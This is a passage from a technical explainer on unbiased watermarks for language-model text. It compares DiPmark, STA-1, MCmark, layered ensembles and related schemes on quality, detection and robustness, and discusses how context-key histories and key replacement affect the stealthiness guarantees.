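| Correct settings | 0.878 | 0.220 |
| No top-k trimming (correct value: top 50 tokens) | 0.377 | 0.216 |
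| Temperature 0.5 (correct value: 1.0) | 0.049 | 0.133 |
| A different version of the model | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| No article in the prompt | 0.011 | 0.024 |

δ-reweight is much stronger when the settings are right, but it is also more fragile. A small error in the probabilities shifts the boundaries between segments, and the cipher may then point to a neighbouring token. Under γ-reweight, most tokens stay on the same side of the midpoint.

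Both rules need far more tokens for detection when the detector doesn't have the article. A false positive rate of one in a million requires a score of about 16.2. With the article, reaching that score takes about 19 tokens under δ-reweight and 74 under γ-reweight. Without it, δ-reweight needs about 1,500 tokens and γ-reweight about 660, and these two figures may be too low. Every token scores zero when d = 1, so the best of the eleven totals can never be negative, and a mean score as small as 0.01 may come partly from choosing the best total.

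Running the model also takes time, although one pass over a finished text is much faster than generating it. In tests for the DiPmark paper, Wu and colleagues needed 412 seconds to check 1,000 texts with ZMH's detector and 90 seconds with their own, which uses neither the model nor the prompt.

Hu and colleagues tried a detector without the model too. They replaced the single number of δ-reweight with a list of random numbers, one for each token, which amounts to Aaronson's rule. The average score per token is then

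$$\ln 2-\sum_t p(t)^2,$$

which is positive only when the model has a real choice. For A, B and C it is 0.31, less than a third of the likelihood-ratio score. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is −0.29, so a near-certain token counts against the watermark when it should count for nothing. In summarization, this detector averaged 0.078 per token. In translation, where entropy is lower, the average was −0.104, and the test could not detect the mark at all.

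ZMH's original detector needs the language model, but γ-reweight can be detected without it. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls the original detection method "not model-agnostic", but its benchmark groups γ-reweight with the schemes that can be detected by simply counting green tokens. Counting works because γ-reweight favours tokens late in the shuffled order, which the key holder can recompute without the model.

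### Quality in the 2023–24 experiments

To test quality, Hu and colleagues summarized 11,490 news articles with BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters, and translated 1,999 examples from English to Romanian with MBart, a related multilingual model. They compared the output under each rule with unmarked output and with output from the red-green list, with half the vocabulary green.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, much as BLEU does for translations.

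| Method | Perplexity, summaries | ROUGE-1, summaries | BLEU, translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 5.02 | 38.56 | 21.8 |
| δ-reweight | 5.02 | 38.57 | 21.7 |
| γ-reweight | 5.02 | 38.60 | 21.8 |
| Red-green list, δ = 1 | 5.31 | 38.20 | 21.0 |
| Red-green list, δ = 2 | 6.25 | 37.17 | 19.5 |

The standard error of each perplexity figure was about 0.02, so the experiment could have detected even a small loss. The uncertainty for BLEU was larger, at 0.3, but the red-green list with δ = 2 still scored well below the rest. Later runs with the larger model Llama 2 showed the same pattern. The perplexity of its poems was 2.73 without a mark, 2.71 with either ZMH rule, and 3.92 with the red-green list at δ = 2.

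These results were expected, since the proof shows that no average score can change. The experiments add evidence that the hash function and the software behave like the idealised ciphers in the proof.

The mean detection score per token was 0.88 for δ-reweight and 0.22 for γ-reweight in summarization, and 0.42 and 0.11 in translation. γ-reweight therefore needs about four times as much text to provide the same evidence.

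In another test, Hu and colleagues generated only 16 tokens for each of 512 prompts and measured how often a marked text outscored an unmarked one, where chance is 50%. Marked texts scored higher 99.97% of the time with δ-reweight, 99.4% with γ-reweight, and 97.1% with the red-green list at δ = 2. After 30% of the tokens were replaced at random, these figures fell to 81.5%, 75.7% and 79.6%. The comparison favours ZMH because its detector could use the model's probabilities and the red-green test could not. γ-reweight still did worse than the red-green list on the altered texts.

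A 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues gives a newer comparison of quality, using one summary for each of 1,000 prompts. Perplexity was 6.39 for unmarked text, 6.49 for γ-reweight and 8.37 for the red-green list with δ = 2. The small rise for γ-reweight is probably noise, since the other unbiased schemes ranged from 6.19 to 6.58, on both sides of the unmarked figure.

These quality comparisons average scores over many different prompts, with one response to each, so they are relevant only to 1-shot stealthiness. A watermark that made the model return the same summary whenever a user resubmitted an article could have received the same scores.

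## How does DiPmark work, and what have later schemes improved?

DiPmark (Wu et al., 2024) keeps the shuffled vocabulary of γ-reweight but can detect the watermark without the language model or the prompt. It also generalises γ-reweight, which always cuts the line of probabilities at its midpoint, by letting the provider choose the cut point α.

### Two cuts, mixed

As in γ-reweight, the sampler lays the shuffled tokens along a line from 0 to 1. Suppose it discards everything before the point α and stretches the rest to fill the line. If F(i) is the total probability of the first i tokens, the new cumulative probability is

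$$\frac{\max(F(i)-\alpha,\,0)}{1-\alpha}.$$

This favours tokens late in the order, so it would leave a mark, but it is biased unless α is exactly one half. DiPmark therefore makes a second cut at 1 − α and mixes the two resulting distributions with weights 1 − α and α. The weights cancel the stretching factors, which leaves

$$A(i)=\max\big(F(i)-\alpha,\,0\big)+\max\big(F(i)-(1-\alpha),\,0\big).$$

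The new probability of a token is A(i) − A(i−1), as before. For α below 0.5, DiPmark removes the probability in the first α of the line, leaves the middle unchanged, and doubles the probability in the last α. A larger α moves more probability and makes the watermark stronger. At α = 0.5 there is no middle, so the formula becomes max(2F(i) − 1, 0) and DiPmark is identical to γ-reweight.

Take the earlier distribution, with A at 0.5, B at 0.3 and C at 0.2, in the order A, B, C. With α = 0.3, the values of A(i) are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so A gets 0.2, B gets 0.4 and C gets 0.4. γ-reweight would have given 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging over all six orders shows why DiPmark needs both cuts:

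| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0.3 only | 0.548 | 0.262 | 0.190 |
| Cut at 0.7 only | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.222 |
| Mixture with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Like the proof for γ-reweight, the proof pairs each order with its reverse. Cutting an order at α keeps whatever lies beyond α. Reversing the order mirrors the line, so cutting the reversed order at 1 − α keeps exactly what lay before α in the original. Together, these two cuts keep every part of every token once, and the weights undo the stretching, so their contributions add up to the token's original probability. The other two cuts, at 1 − α in the original order and at α in the reverse, add the same amount again. A token's probabilities under the two orders therefore sum to twice its original probability.

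Neither cut has this partner on its own. A cut at 0.3 keeps the middle of the line in both an order and its reverse, but keeps each end in only one of them. Long segments such as A's are more likely to cover the middle, so A gains probability. A cut at 0.7 never keeps the middle, so A loses probability.

### Counting green tokens

To test a text, the key holder recomputes the ordering at each position, colours the first part red and the rest green, and counts the green tokens. DiPmark uses γ for the red share of the vocabulary, whereas the red-green list used it for the green share. The two definitions are equivalent at the usual value of 0.5.

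The sampler divides the token order by probability and the detector divides it by number of tokens, so the detector needs no probabilities. The two dividing points are rarely the same, but the sampler always shifts probability towards the end of the order, where the green tokens are. If the red tokens hold half the probability and α is 0.4, their share falls from 50% to 10%. If a single token with probability 0.99 is red, the red share only falls from 99% to 98%.

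The test statistic is the excess of green tokens over the expected share. For a text of n tokens with L green ones,

$$\Phi=\frac{L}{n}-(1-\gamma).$$

The probability that unmarked text reaches an excess of t satisfies

$$P(\Phi\ge t)\le \exp\!\big(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(1-\gamma+t\,\|\,1-\gamma)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the observed share of green tokens with the expected share. The proof resembles the one that limits ZMH's false alarms. It bounds the average of an exponential of the green-token count, which implies that high counts are rare.

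Wu and colleagues use this conservative bound in place of the z-test. In their example, 57 of a text's 100 tokens are green. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.08, low enough to flag the text at a 10% false positive rate, while the bound gives 0.37. The exact binomial probability is about 0.097, so the z-test slightly understates the probability of a false positive and the bound overstates it almost fourfold. In a text of 200 tokens, a 1% false positive rate requires about 122 green tokens under the bound and 117 under the z-test.

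Like the z-test, the bound does not cover repetitive text unless the detector drops the repeats, and the published detector counts them all.

### How many edits the mark is certain to survive

The detector only counts green tokens, so the damage from an edit is the number of green tokens it removes. Changing one token can turn it from green to red. It also changes the context keys of the next a tokens, where a is the length of the context key, and in the worst case those all turn red too. One edit therefore removes at most a + 1 green tokens.

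Suppose somebody edits a share ε of the n tokens. The count falls by at most (a + 1)εn. If all the edits are insertions, the text also grows to (1 + ε)n tokens, which dilutes the green share further. The detector still flags the text if

$$\frac{L-(a+1)\varepsilon n}{(1+\varepsilon)n}-(1-\gamma)\ \ge\ z,$$

where z is the excess required for detection (not the z-score of the earlier test). Solving for ε gives what Wu and colleagues call the certified radius,

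$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{\Phi-z}{2+a-\gamma+z}.$$

No set of edits that stays within this share can remove the mark, however cleverly the editor chooses them.

In a text of 260 tokens with γ = 0.5, the threshold z for a 1% false positive rate is 0.094. If 75% of the tokens are green, Φ is 0.25. With a one-token context key, the certified radius is 6%, or about 15 edits. With a five-token key, as in ZMH, it falls to 2.4%, or 6 edits. Random edits do much less harm than worst-case edits, because a token with a scrambled context still has an even chance of being green.

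### The experiments of 2024

The first tests of DiPmark followed those for ZMH. For values of α from 0.3 to 0.5, summaries had a perplexity of 5.00 to 5.02, compared with 5.02 for unmarked text, and translations had a BLEU score of 21.8 to 22.1, compared with 21.8 for unmarked text. DiPmark's detector checked 1,000 texts in 90 seconds, while the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues took 12 hours to check the same texts.

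Wu and colleagues tested detection on about 500 watermarked texts of roughly 260 tokens, generated with Llama 2. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 97.9% of the DiPmark texts with α = 0.45 and 98.3% with α = 0.5. The same detector caught 97.2% of the texts marked with the red-green list at δ = 1.5 and 99.8% at δ = 2. The red-green texts had perplexities of 3.56 and 3.92, compared with about 3.15 for DiPmark.

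They then replaced tokens at random and measured the AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one:

| Tokens replaced | DiPmark, α = 0.45 | Red-green list | ZMH |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.930 |
| 20% | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.839 |
| 30% | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.757 |

DiPmark survived edits as well as the red-green list scheme did, without that scheme's bias. But the experiment used a single-token context key, which makes the watermark most resistant to edits but also makes its rule hardest to keep secret.

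Wu and colleagues also tested DiPmark on GPT-4, whose interface revealed the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. They set the probability of every other token to zero, applied DiPmark with α = 0.45, and generated 100 pieces of fiction of 200 tokens each. The detector identified 97 of them at a false positive rate below 1%. The test showed that someone outside the company can watermark a commercial model's text, although the watermark preserved the distribution over those five tokens rather than GPT-4's full distribution.

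### STA-1 samples twice

Within months, Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler rule, STA-1 ("sampling one then accepting"), in *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models*. The sampler draws a token from the model's own distribution and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the sampler draws once more and keeps the second token, whatever its colour.

Let r be the total probability of the red tokens. A green token t can appear on either draw and a red one only on the second, so the rule multiplies p(t) by 1 + r if t is green and by r if it is red. Over random colourings with a green share γ, t is green with probability γ, so the 1 adds γ to the average multiplier, and r adds 1 − γ. The multiplier therefore averages 1, and the rule is unbiased.

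Mao and colleagues mainly argue that STA-1 carries less risk when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. Under STA-1, the right token gets 0.96 or 0.64, depending on the colouring. Under γ-reweight, or DiPmark with α = 0.4, it gets 1 or 0.6, and if the cipher determines the token, it gets 1 or 0. They prove that STA-1 has the lowest variance of these methods and argue that a cautious user would prefer it.

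The argument fails for a single answer, because the wrong token appears with probability 0.2 under all of these rules. The variance matters when the same cipher is used again. A programmer who repeatedly asks for the same line of code could then get the wrong token every time under the most extreme rule, but at most 36% of the time under STA-1.

STA-1 changes the token probabilities less than γ-reweight does, which also makes its watermark weaker. If the red tokens hold half the probability, STA-1 reduces their share to 25%, while γ-reweight reduces it to zero. Mao and colleagues also offer STA-M, a stronger but biased version that draws several times where entropy is high.

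### MCmark uses more than two colours

The largest improvement in a single-layer rule came from dividing the vocabulary into more parts. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MCmark, which splits the vocabulary into l segments of equal size. The cipher picks one segment uniformly at random, and the sampler raises that segment's probability as far as possible without introducing bias.

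A segment with total probability P must keep that probability on average over l equally likely choices of segment, so when it is chosen, its probability can be at most lP, capped at 1. If lP is below 1, the remaining 1 − lP goes to segments whose own lP exceeds 1, in proportion to the excess. Tokens within a segment keep their relative probabilities.

With A, B and C as three separate segments, the values of lP are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6:

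| Chosen segment | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The token lies in the chosen segment 83% of the time, compared with 33% in unmarked text. The detector counts these matches and computes the exact binomial probability of finding at least that many in unmarked text. This avoids the z-test's approximation and DiPmark's overly conservative bound.

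With only two segments, MCmark produces no more matches on average than γ-reweight does. Its advantage comes from using more segments, because a match that happens by chance 1 time in 20 is stronger evidence than one that happens half the time. If the next token has two candidates in different segments, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the mark raises the match rate by one percentage point with either 2 or 20 segments. But reaching four standard deviations above chance takes about 40,000 such tokens with 2 segments and 7,600 with 20.

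Using too many segments weakens detection, because the model's probability is then spread very unevenly among them and many chosen segments contain almost none. It also makes the watermark less resistant to edits, since a replaced token still matches by chance half the time with 2 segments but only one time in 20 with 20 segments. In the experiments, detection improved and then worsened as the number of segments, l, increased, and Chen and colleagues chose l = 20.

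On text from Llama 2, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, MCmark detected 98.4% of watermarked texts, compared with 81.8% for γ-reweight, 78.8% for DiPmark with α = 0.4, and 71.6% for STA-1. The red-green list with δ = 2 detected 98.8%, so for the first time in these comparisons an unbiased rule roughly matched a strongly biased one. After 20% of the tokens were randomly replaced, MCmark still detected 88.8%, compared with 31.1% for γ-reweight.

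### Stacking layers

Another way to strengthen a mark is to apply it several times. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ENS, a method in which the provider holds n secret keys. The sampler reweights the model's distribution with the first key, reweights the result with the second, and so on, then draws the token from the final distribution. The detector adds up the scores for all n keys.

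The stack is unbiased if the n keys are independent and each layer's rule is unbiased for every possible input distribution. Averaging over the last layer's key gives the distribution that layer received, and repeating this for each earlier layer gives the model's original distribution.

If every layer left an equally strong signal, n layers would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. In practice the gains stop early. On 250-token texts, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detection rate for DiPmark with α = 0.4 rose from 39% with one layer to 67% with five, then fell to 59% with ten. The rate for MCmark rose from 90.4% with one layer to 91.7% with three.

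In *More Haste, Less Speed*, Chen and colleagues explained the decline in February 2026. Their general result on unbiased rules implies that each layer uses up some of the entropy, which leaves the next layer less room for a signal. They proved that the expected share of green tokens also falls or stays level from one layer to the next. They therefore weaken each layer by mixing the marked distribution with the unmarked one in proportions λ and 1 − λ. The rule stays unbiased because the marked distribution averages to the unmarked one. DiPmark needs no such mixing, since a smaller α has a similar effect.

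The table gives the percentage of 250-token texts from Llama 3.2 that they detected at a false positive rate of 0.01%:

| Layers | MCmark, full strength | MCmark, λ = 0.8 | DiPmark, α = 0.5 | DiPmark, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 77.1 | 40.4 | 38.6 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| 4 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 63.9 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 64.1 | 67.2 |

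The weaker rule detects fewer texts than the stronger one with one layer, but more with three or more layers. With five layers, the gain for MCmark is small, at about two percentage points, but the weaker rule also detected more texts on a second model, at two text lengths, and with SynthID-Text. This gives a reason to set DiPmark's α to a value other than 0.5, which had detected the most text in a single layer without reducing average quality.

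*BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses layers to hide a message as well. Each layer splits the vocabulary into two halves, and a pseudorandom coin flip decides which half gains probability and which loses it. The two outcomes change each token's probability by equal and opposite amounts, so the rule is unbiased. At full strength, a single layer is the same as MCmark with two segments.

To encode a message, the sampler picks one message bit at each position and reverses every coin flip there if the bit is 1. A reversed fair coin is still fair, so the message introduces no bias. The detector counts one vote per layer from each token on the value of the bit picked at that position, then decodes each bit by majority.

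With ten layers, Feng and colleagues' BiMark recovered 95.3% of the bits of an 8-bit message from texts of only 50 tokens, compared with 78.8% for MPAC, a multi-bit version of the red-green list. For a 32-bit message, BiMark recovered 66.4% and MPAC 51.0%. MPAC matched BiMark's accuracy on 8-bit messages in texts of 300 tokens, but only at a strength that changes the model's distribution. Summaries and translations watermarked with BiMark scored within the margin of error of unmarked ones.

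### Making better use of low entropy

Better rules and more layers still depend on the entropy of each token. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) optimised how a watermark uses a given supply of random numbers to raise detection and limit distortion. They derived the two schemes in the title from this analysis and also found a link to the theory of error-correcting codes. The schemes are meant for near-deterministic text such as code, and a provider can tune them to accept a little distortion in return for easier detection.

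*TTMark*, from September 2026, describes how to mark tokens in pairs. The sampler computes the joint distribution of the next two tokens and applies an unbiased rule to the pair as if it were a single token from a much larger vocabulary. If each token has entropy h and the signal grows in proportion to entropy, a text of T tokens yields T/2 pairs, each with a signal proportional to 2h. The total signal is the same, but the noise comes from half as many items, so the z-score rises by a factor of √2.

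Pairing tokens produced larger measured gains than using weaker layers. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, on the shorter of two text lengths, pairing raised detection of the MCmark ensemble from 54.0% to 81.8% and of the DiPmark ensemble from 23.9% to 47.2%. However, the model must evaluate the continuation of every plausible first token, which TTMark does in one batch. Inserting or deleting a word also shifts the boundaries between pairs, so the detector must search for the right alignment after editing.

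### A common comparison

Most of these figures come from the papers that introduced the schemes, and each paper used its own models and text lengths. UWBench, a September 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares the single-layer rules and SynthID-Text on the same three recent open models, with texts of about 500 tokens. The table shows the percentage of marked texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%. The first column is an average over models and datasets. The other columns give the detection rate after random token replacement and after rewriting by DIPPER, a paraphrasing model.

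| Scheme | Unaltered | 10% replaced | 30% replaced | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiPmark, α = 0.4 | 74.1 | 21.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| γ-reweight | 75.9 | 27.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| STA-1 | 73.8 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| MCmark, 10 segments | 97.1 | 96.1 | 39.3 | 5.1 |
| SynthID-Text | 97.3 | 26.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Red-green list, δ = 2 | 96.6 | 91.7 | 62.1 | 1.4 |

DiPmark detected a far smaller share of texts here than the 98% it detected in 2024, although the texts were almost twice as long. The newer models probably concentrate more probability on a few next tokens than Llama 2 did, which would leave less room for a watermark. γ-reweight detected slightly more texts than DiPmark, as expected, since it is the same rule at full strength. All three older unbiased rules detected about three quarters of the texts, so STA-1 improved on DiPmark in simplicity and variance but not in detection.

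The ranking on unaltered text agrees with the earlier papers, but the robustness figures are less certain. The benchmark detects 26% of SynthID-Text outputs after 10% replacement, while Chen and colleagues detected 81% in a similar test with a stricter false positive rate and shorter texts. In the benchmark, p-values varied about four times as much after paraphrasing as after 30% replacement, so Wu and colleagues give paraphrasing less weight in their overall scores. After paraphrasing, no unbiased rule in the table was detected in more than about 5% of texts.

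### Which schemes still need a history

None of these improvements removes the problem of repeated ciphers. DiPmark's generation algorithm and the ENS ensemble both keep a history of context keys, including when ENS stacks layers of MCmark.

The published algorithms for STA-1 and for MCmark on its own keep no such record, and their proofs of unbiasedness cover one token at a time. STA-1 uses only the last token as its context key, so it reuses the same green list after every "the". Without a history, neither scheme is guaranteed to be unbiased even for a single response. BiMark's proofs likewise assume independent coin flips. HeavyWater and SimplexWater accept random numbers from any source, so the provider must decide how to handle repeats.

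*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes skipping repeats as a standard requirement of unbiased watermarking. Its scheme computes two context keys for each token and leaves the token unmarked if either key has already occurred in the same response, which gives a guarantee for K = 1.

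## What happens when the same context comes up again?

ZMH and DiPmark keep their ciphers independent by leaving a token unmarked when its context key is already in the history. Unmarked tokens carry no watermark signal, and how much signal is lost depends mainly on how many responses share one history.

### The lookup at each token

Hu and colleagues set out the procedure as a short loop, and Wu and colleagues use almost the same one for DiPmark. For each new token, the sampler does the following:

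1. It gets the next-token distribution P_M from the model.
2. It computes the context key from the last few tokens.
3. It looks for that key in the history.
4. If the key is there, it draws the token from P_M with ordinary random numbers.
5. If the key is not there, it adds the key to the history, computes the cipher, reweights P_M and draws the token from the result.

Hu and colleagues suggest a prompt that shows why step 4 matters, which asks for a sequence of random bits with five dots between consecutive bits. If each dot is one token and the context key is five tokens long, the key is five dots for every bit after the first. Without a history, the sampler uses the same cipher for all these bits, and δ-reweight makes them identical. With a history, the cipher determines only the second bit, and the sampler draws the later ones at random.

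A provider could also run the watermark without a history. Hu and colleagues consider this acceptable for quality in many cases, because context keys rarely repeat in most text, but it loses the guarantee for multiple responses. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) also reports that outsiders can reliably detect δ-reweight, γ-reweight and DiPmark when these watermarks run without a history.

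The DiPmark paper describes step 4 in two ways. Its algorithm samples from the unmarked distribution, but its text has the sampler combine the repeated context key with another secret key. Both methods keep the ciphers independent, and using a second secret key would also keep the token marked. The detector would then need to determine which secret key the sampler had used. It could do this by counting earlier occurrences of the context within one complete, unedited response, but not if the context had first come up in somebody else's response. The published detector takes a single secret key, which matches the algorithm but not the text.

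### Why skipping restores independence

The proof of K-shot stealthiness needs ciphers that are independent across all K responses. To see how a history provides them, fix K prompts and K responses in the order in which the provider generates them. These texts determine every context key, so they also determine which positions repeat an earlier key. At a repeat, the token's probability is P_M, which no cipher affects. Every other position has a context key of its own, and therefore a cipher of its own. The expectation splits into

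$$\prod_{\text{repeats}}P_M(x_i^k\mid\cdot)\;\times\prod_{\text{first uses}}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[P_W(x_i^k\mid\cdot,\theta)\big],$$

where the dot again stands for everything that came before. The unbiased rule turns each factor on the right into P_M, as in the earlier proof.

In the coin service, every request has the same context, so with a history only the first answer depends on the key. The first answer is 0 with probability 1/2, and the second is a fair toss, so two zeros have probability 1/4, as they would without a watermark. The service now passes the test for any number of requests, but it can mark only one bit with each key.

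### How far the history must reach

The argument fails if any two of the K responses come from separate histories, because both could then use the same cipher. Hu and colleagues' algorithm takes an initial history as an input, which leaves the scope to the provider. They prove what each choice guarantees:

| When the provider clears the history | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never | K-shot stealthy for every K |
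| After each batch of b responses | b-shot stealthy |
| After each response | 1-shot stealthy |

The guarantee for batches applies only to responses in the same batch. If a user sends the same prompt twice, the requests may fall into different batches, and the two answers can then share ciphers. With the dotted bits, a provider that clears the history between the two requests would return the same second bit both times under δ-reweight.

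DiPmark's algorithm has no such input and starts a new history each time it runs, so as written it guarantees only that each individual response is unbiased. Wu and colleagues' formal result also covers just one response, although part of their motivation is that users could expose a biased watermark by sampling many times.

Neither team tested a single history shared by all users, which Jiang and colleagues consider necessary. Both teams cleared the history before each batch in their experiments, so the published detection rates leave out most of the drop in detection that a permanent record would cause.

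A separate history for each user would be a compromise. It would protect the provider from a user who works alone, and it would fill up more slowly than a shared history. Two users who compare their answers, or one user with two accounts, could still find tokens that share a cipher.

### Each secret key has a limited supply

With a permanent history, the sampler can mark at most one token for each context key. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 possible one-token context keys. The sampler can therefore mark at most 32,000 tokens with one secret key, the equivalent of 64 responses of 500 tokens.

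In practice the watermark would fade sooner and less evenly. The sampler can mark the token after "the" only once, so the context keys for common words run out in the first response or two. Most keys would still be unused at that point, but they belong to tokens that seldom come up.

There are about 3 × 10²² five-token context keys, so a service that wrote a million 500-token responses a day would need about 180 billion years to use them all. But the keys from stock phrases, standard introductions and boilerplate code come up constantly, and each key works only once.

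Popular prompts cause a similar problem. In DiPmark, the context key for the first token of a response is the end of the prompt, so if thousands of people send the same prompt, only one of them receives a marked first token. Each later response stays unmarked as long as it repeats wording the sampler has already produced. Once the wording differs, the context keys are new and marking resumes. Jiang and colleagues warn that an attacker could easily remove the watermark during generation. One way would be to request the same text many times and keep one of the later responses.

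*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), a project in which AI agents design new watermarks, keeps a history of contexts within a single request. It rejects a history that spans requests because the sampler would eventually stop applying the watermark. With one-token keys, this would happen soon. With five-token keys, it would take a very long time for text as a whole, but not for the phrases and prompts that people use most.

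### How repeats weaken detection

Unmarked tokens shorten the marked text and can also add noise to the detector's score. When a context key repeats within one response, the detector can recognise the repeat and ignore the token that follows. But if the sampler first used the key in another customer's response, the key looks new to the detector, which then scores a token that carries no signal.

Jiang and colleagues calculate the effect for StealthInk, whose sampler avoids a set of red tokens that depends on the hidden message. Let R be the probability that the model gives to the red tokens, m the number of message bits per token, and p the share of context keys in the text that have occurred before. The chance of drawing a red token is then

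$$P(\text{red})=(1-p)\,\frac{R}{2^{m+1}}+p\,R.$$

The watermark reduces the chance from R to R/2^(m+1) at a new context key but leaves it at R at a repeated one. With one message bit and R = 0.5, the chance is 0.125 if no keys repeat, 0.2 if a fifth of them repeat, and 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, if all of them repeat.

Jiang and colleagues find that detection needs far more tokens at p = 0.2 than at p = 0. With false positive and false negative rates of 1%, a normal approximation using these red-token chances gives about 27 tokens for p = 0, 49 for p = 0.2 and 143 for p = 0.5. The shortage of red tokens is proportional to 1 − p, and the number of tokens needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of the shortage. DiPmark's excess of green tokens shrinks in the same way, so a text in which half the context keys repeat must be at least four times as long as one with no repeats.

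An unmarked token affects ZMH's likelihood-ratio test the same way an edited one does, so with a permanent history the detector would need the clipped score even for unedited text.

The size of p depends on the scope of the history. Within one long report, *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* found that about 4% of positions repeated an earlier four-token context. In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a much higher rate when several responses to one prompt shared a history. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for ten solutions to each of 600 school mathematics problems, in a fixed data format with labelled fields, and marked the text with Aaronson's rule. Only 53% of the positions that the detector scored carried the mark with four-token context keys, and 36% did with two-token keys.

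The shared history reduced detection from 51.6% to 28.6% of responses at a 1% false positive rate. This is a demanding case because the ten solutions use the same numbers and labels and much of the same reasoning. But the history covered only ten responses, and a popular service would receive many more requests for some texts.

### Choosing the length of the context key

A longer context key repeats less often but makes the watermark more fragile, as DiPmark's certified radius shows. Guo and colleagues varied the key length in the same mathematics test, with the ten responses sharing a history. The table gives the percentage of responses detected at a 1% false positive rate.

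| Tokens in the context key | Unaltered | 10% of tokens replaced | 10% inserted or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 36.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 39.9 | 10.6 | 11.7 |

On unaltered text, eight-token keys detected more than twice as many responses as two-token keys. After light editing, the two lengths performed equally well, and intermediate lengths did best. Short keys are more robust to editing, and their disadvantage comes from the shared history.

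Guo and colleagues' scheme, also called SOLO, keeps the shared history but builds the context key differently. The key contains the last two tokens and two "anchors" from further back. The first anchor is the token with the lowest value under a fixed hash function among the ten tokens before those two, and the second is chosen the same way from the twenty before that. Two responses share a context key only if their last two tokens and both anchors match. Most edits leave the anchors in place, because a new token displaces an anchor only if its hash value is lower.

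This raised the marked share from 53% to 68% and the detection rate from 28.6% to 37.1%. Inserting or deleting one token spoiled 5.9 positions on average, compared with 4.4 for plain four-token keys. After 10% of the tokens were replaced, SOLO still detected 14.6% of responses, more than any key length in the table. But its history and its guarantee cover only the responses to one request, so separate requests can still reuse a cipher.

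### Replacing the secret key

When too few unused contexts remain, the provider can replace the secret key and start an empty history. The same context keys then produce new, independent ciphers, so the guarantee holds across the change. But text marked with the old key remains in circulation. Jiang and colleagues point out that the provider must therefore store every key it has used and try all of them on each suspicious text.

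Each additional key tested raises the chance that unmarked text will look marked, so detection requires stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues calculate that at a 1% false positive rate, testing ten keys raises the critical z-score from 2.33 to 3.09. If the signal per token stays the same, reaching the higher score takes about 76% more text.

In ZMH's test, trying A keys raises the threshold by ln A, the same correction that Hu and colleagues make for trying eleven values of d. For a false positive rate of one in a million, trying 1,000 keys would raise the threshold from 16.2 to 23.1. Detecting the watermark in news summaries, with the article available to the detector, would then take about 105 tokens instead of 74 for γ-reweight, and about 26 instead of 19 for δ-reweight.

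The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys, but the computing time grows in direct proportion. Jiang and colleagues used extra secret keys to encode part of a message, and found that checking a text took 0.01 seconds with one key and 1.3 seconds with 128.

One-token context keys make this impractical. A service that writes a million responses of 500 tokens a day produces 500 million tokens. Each secret key can mark at most 32,000 of them, so marking them all would require more than 15,000 new keys a day, or 5.7 million a year. At 0.01 seconds per key, checking one text against a year's keys would take about 16 hours.

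Replacing keys and sharing a history can perform about equally well on a small scale. Guo and colleagues compared the shared history with a method that gives each of the ten responses its own secret key and tests all ten. In the mathematics test, separate keys detected 33.1% of responses and the shared history 28.6%. Across all 26 combinations of model and task, the history detected more in 12 and separate keys in 14, and many of the differences were small.

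### Keeping one record across many servers

A large provider generates text on many servers at once, and a permanent history must cover all of them. If two servers look up the same context key at the same moment and neither finds it, both will use the cipher and their outputs will be correlated. Checking for a key and adding it must therefore be a single step. Guo and colleagues' proof also requires that when several responses reach the same context at the same time, the rule for choosing which one gets the mark must not depend on the cipher. Choosing by a fixed order of responses meets this requirement.

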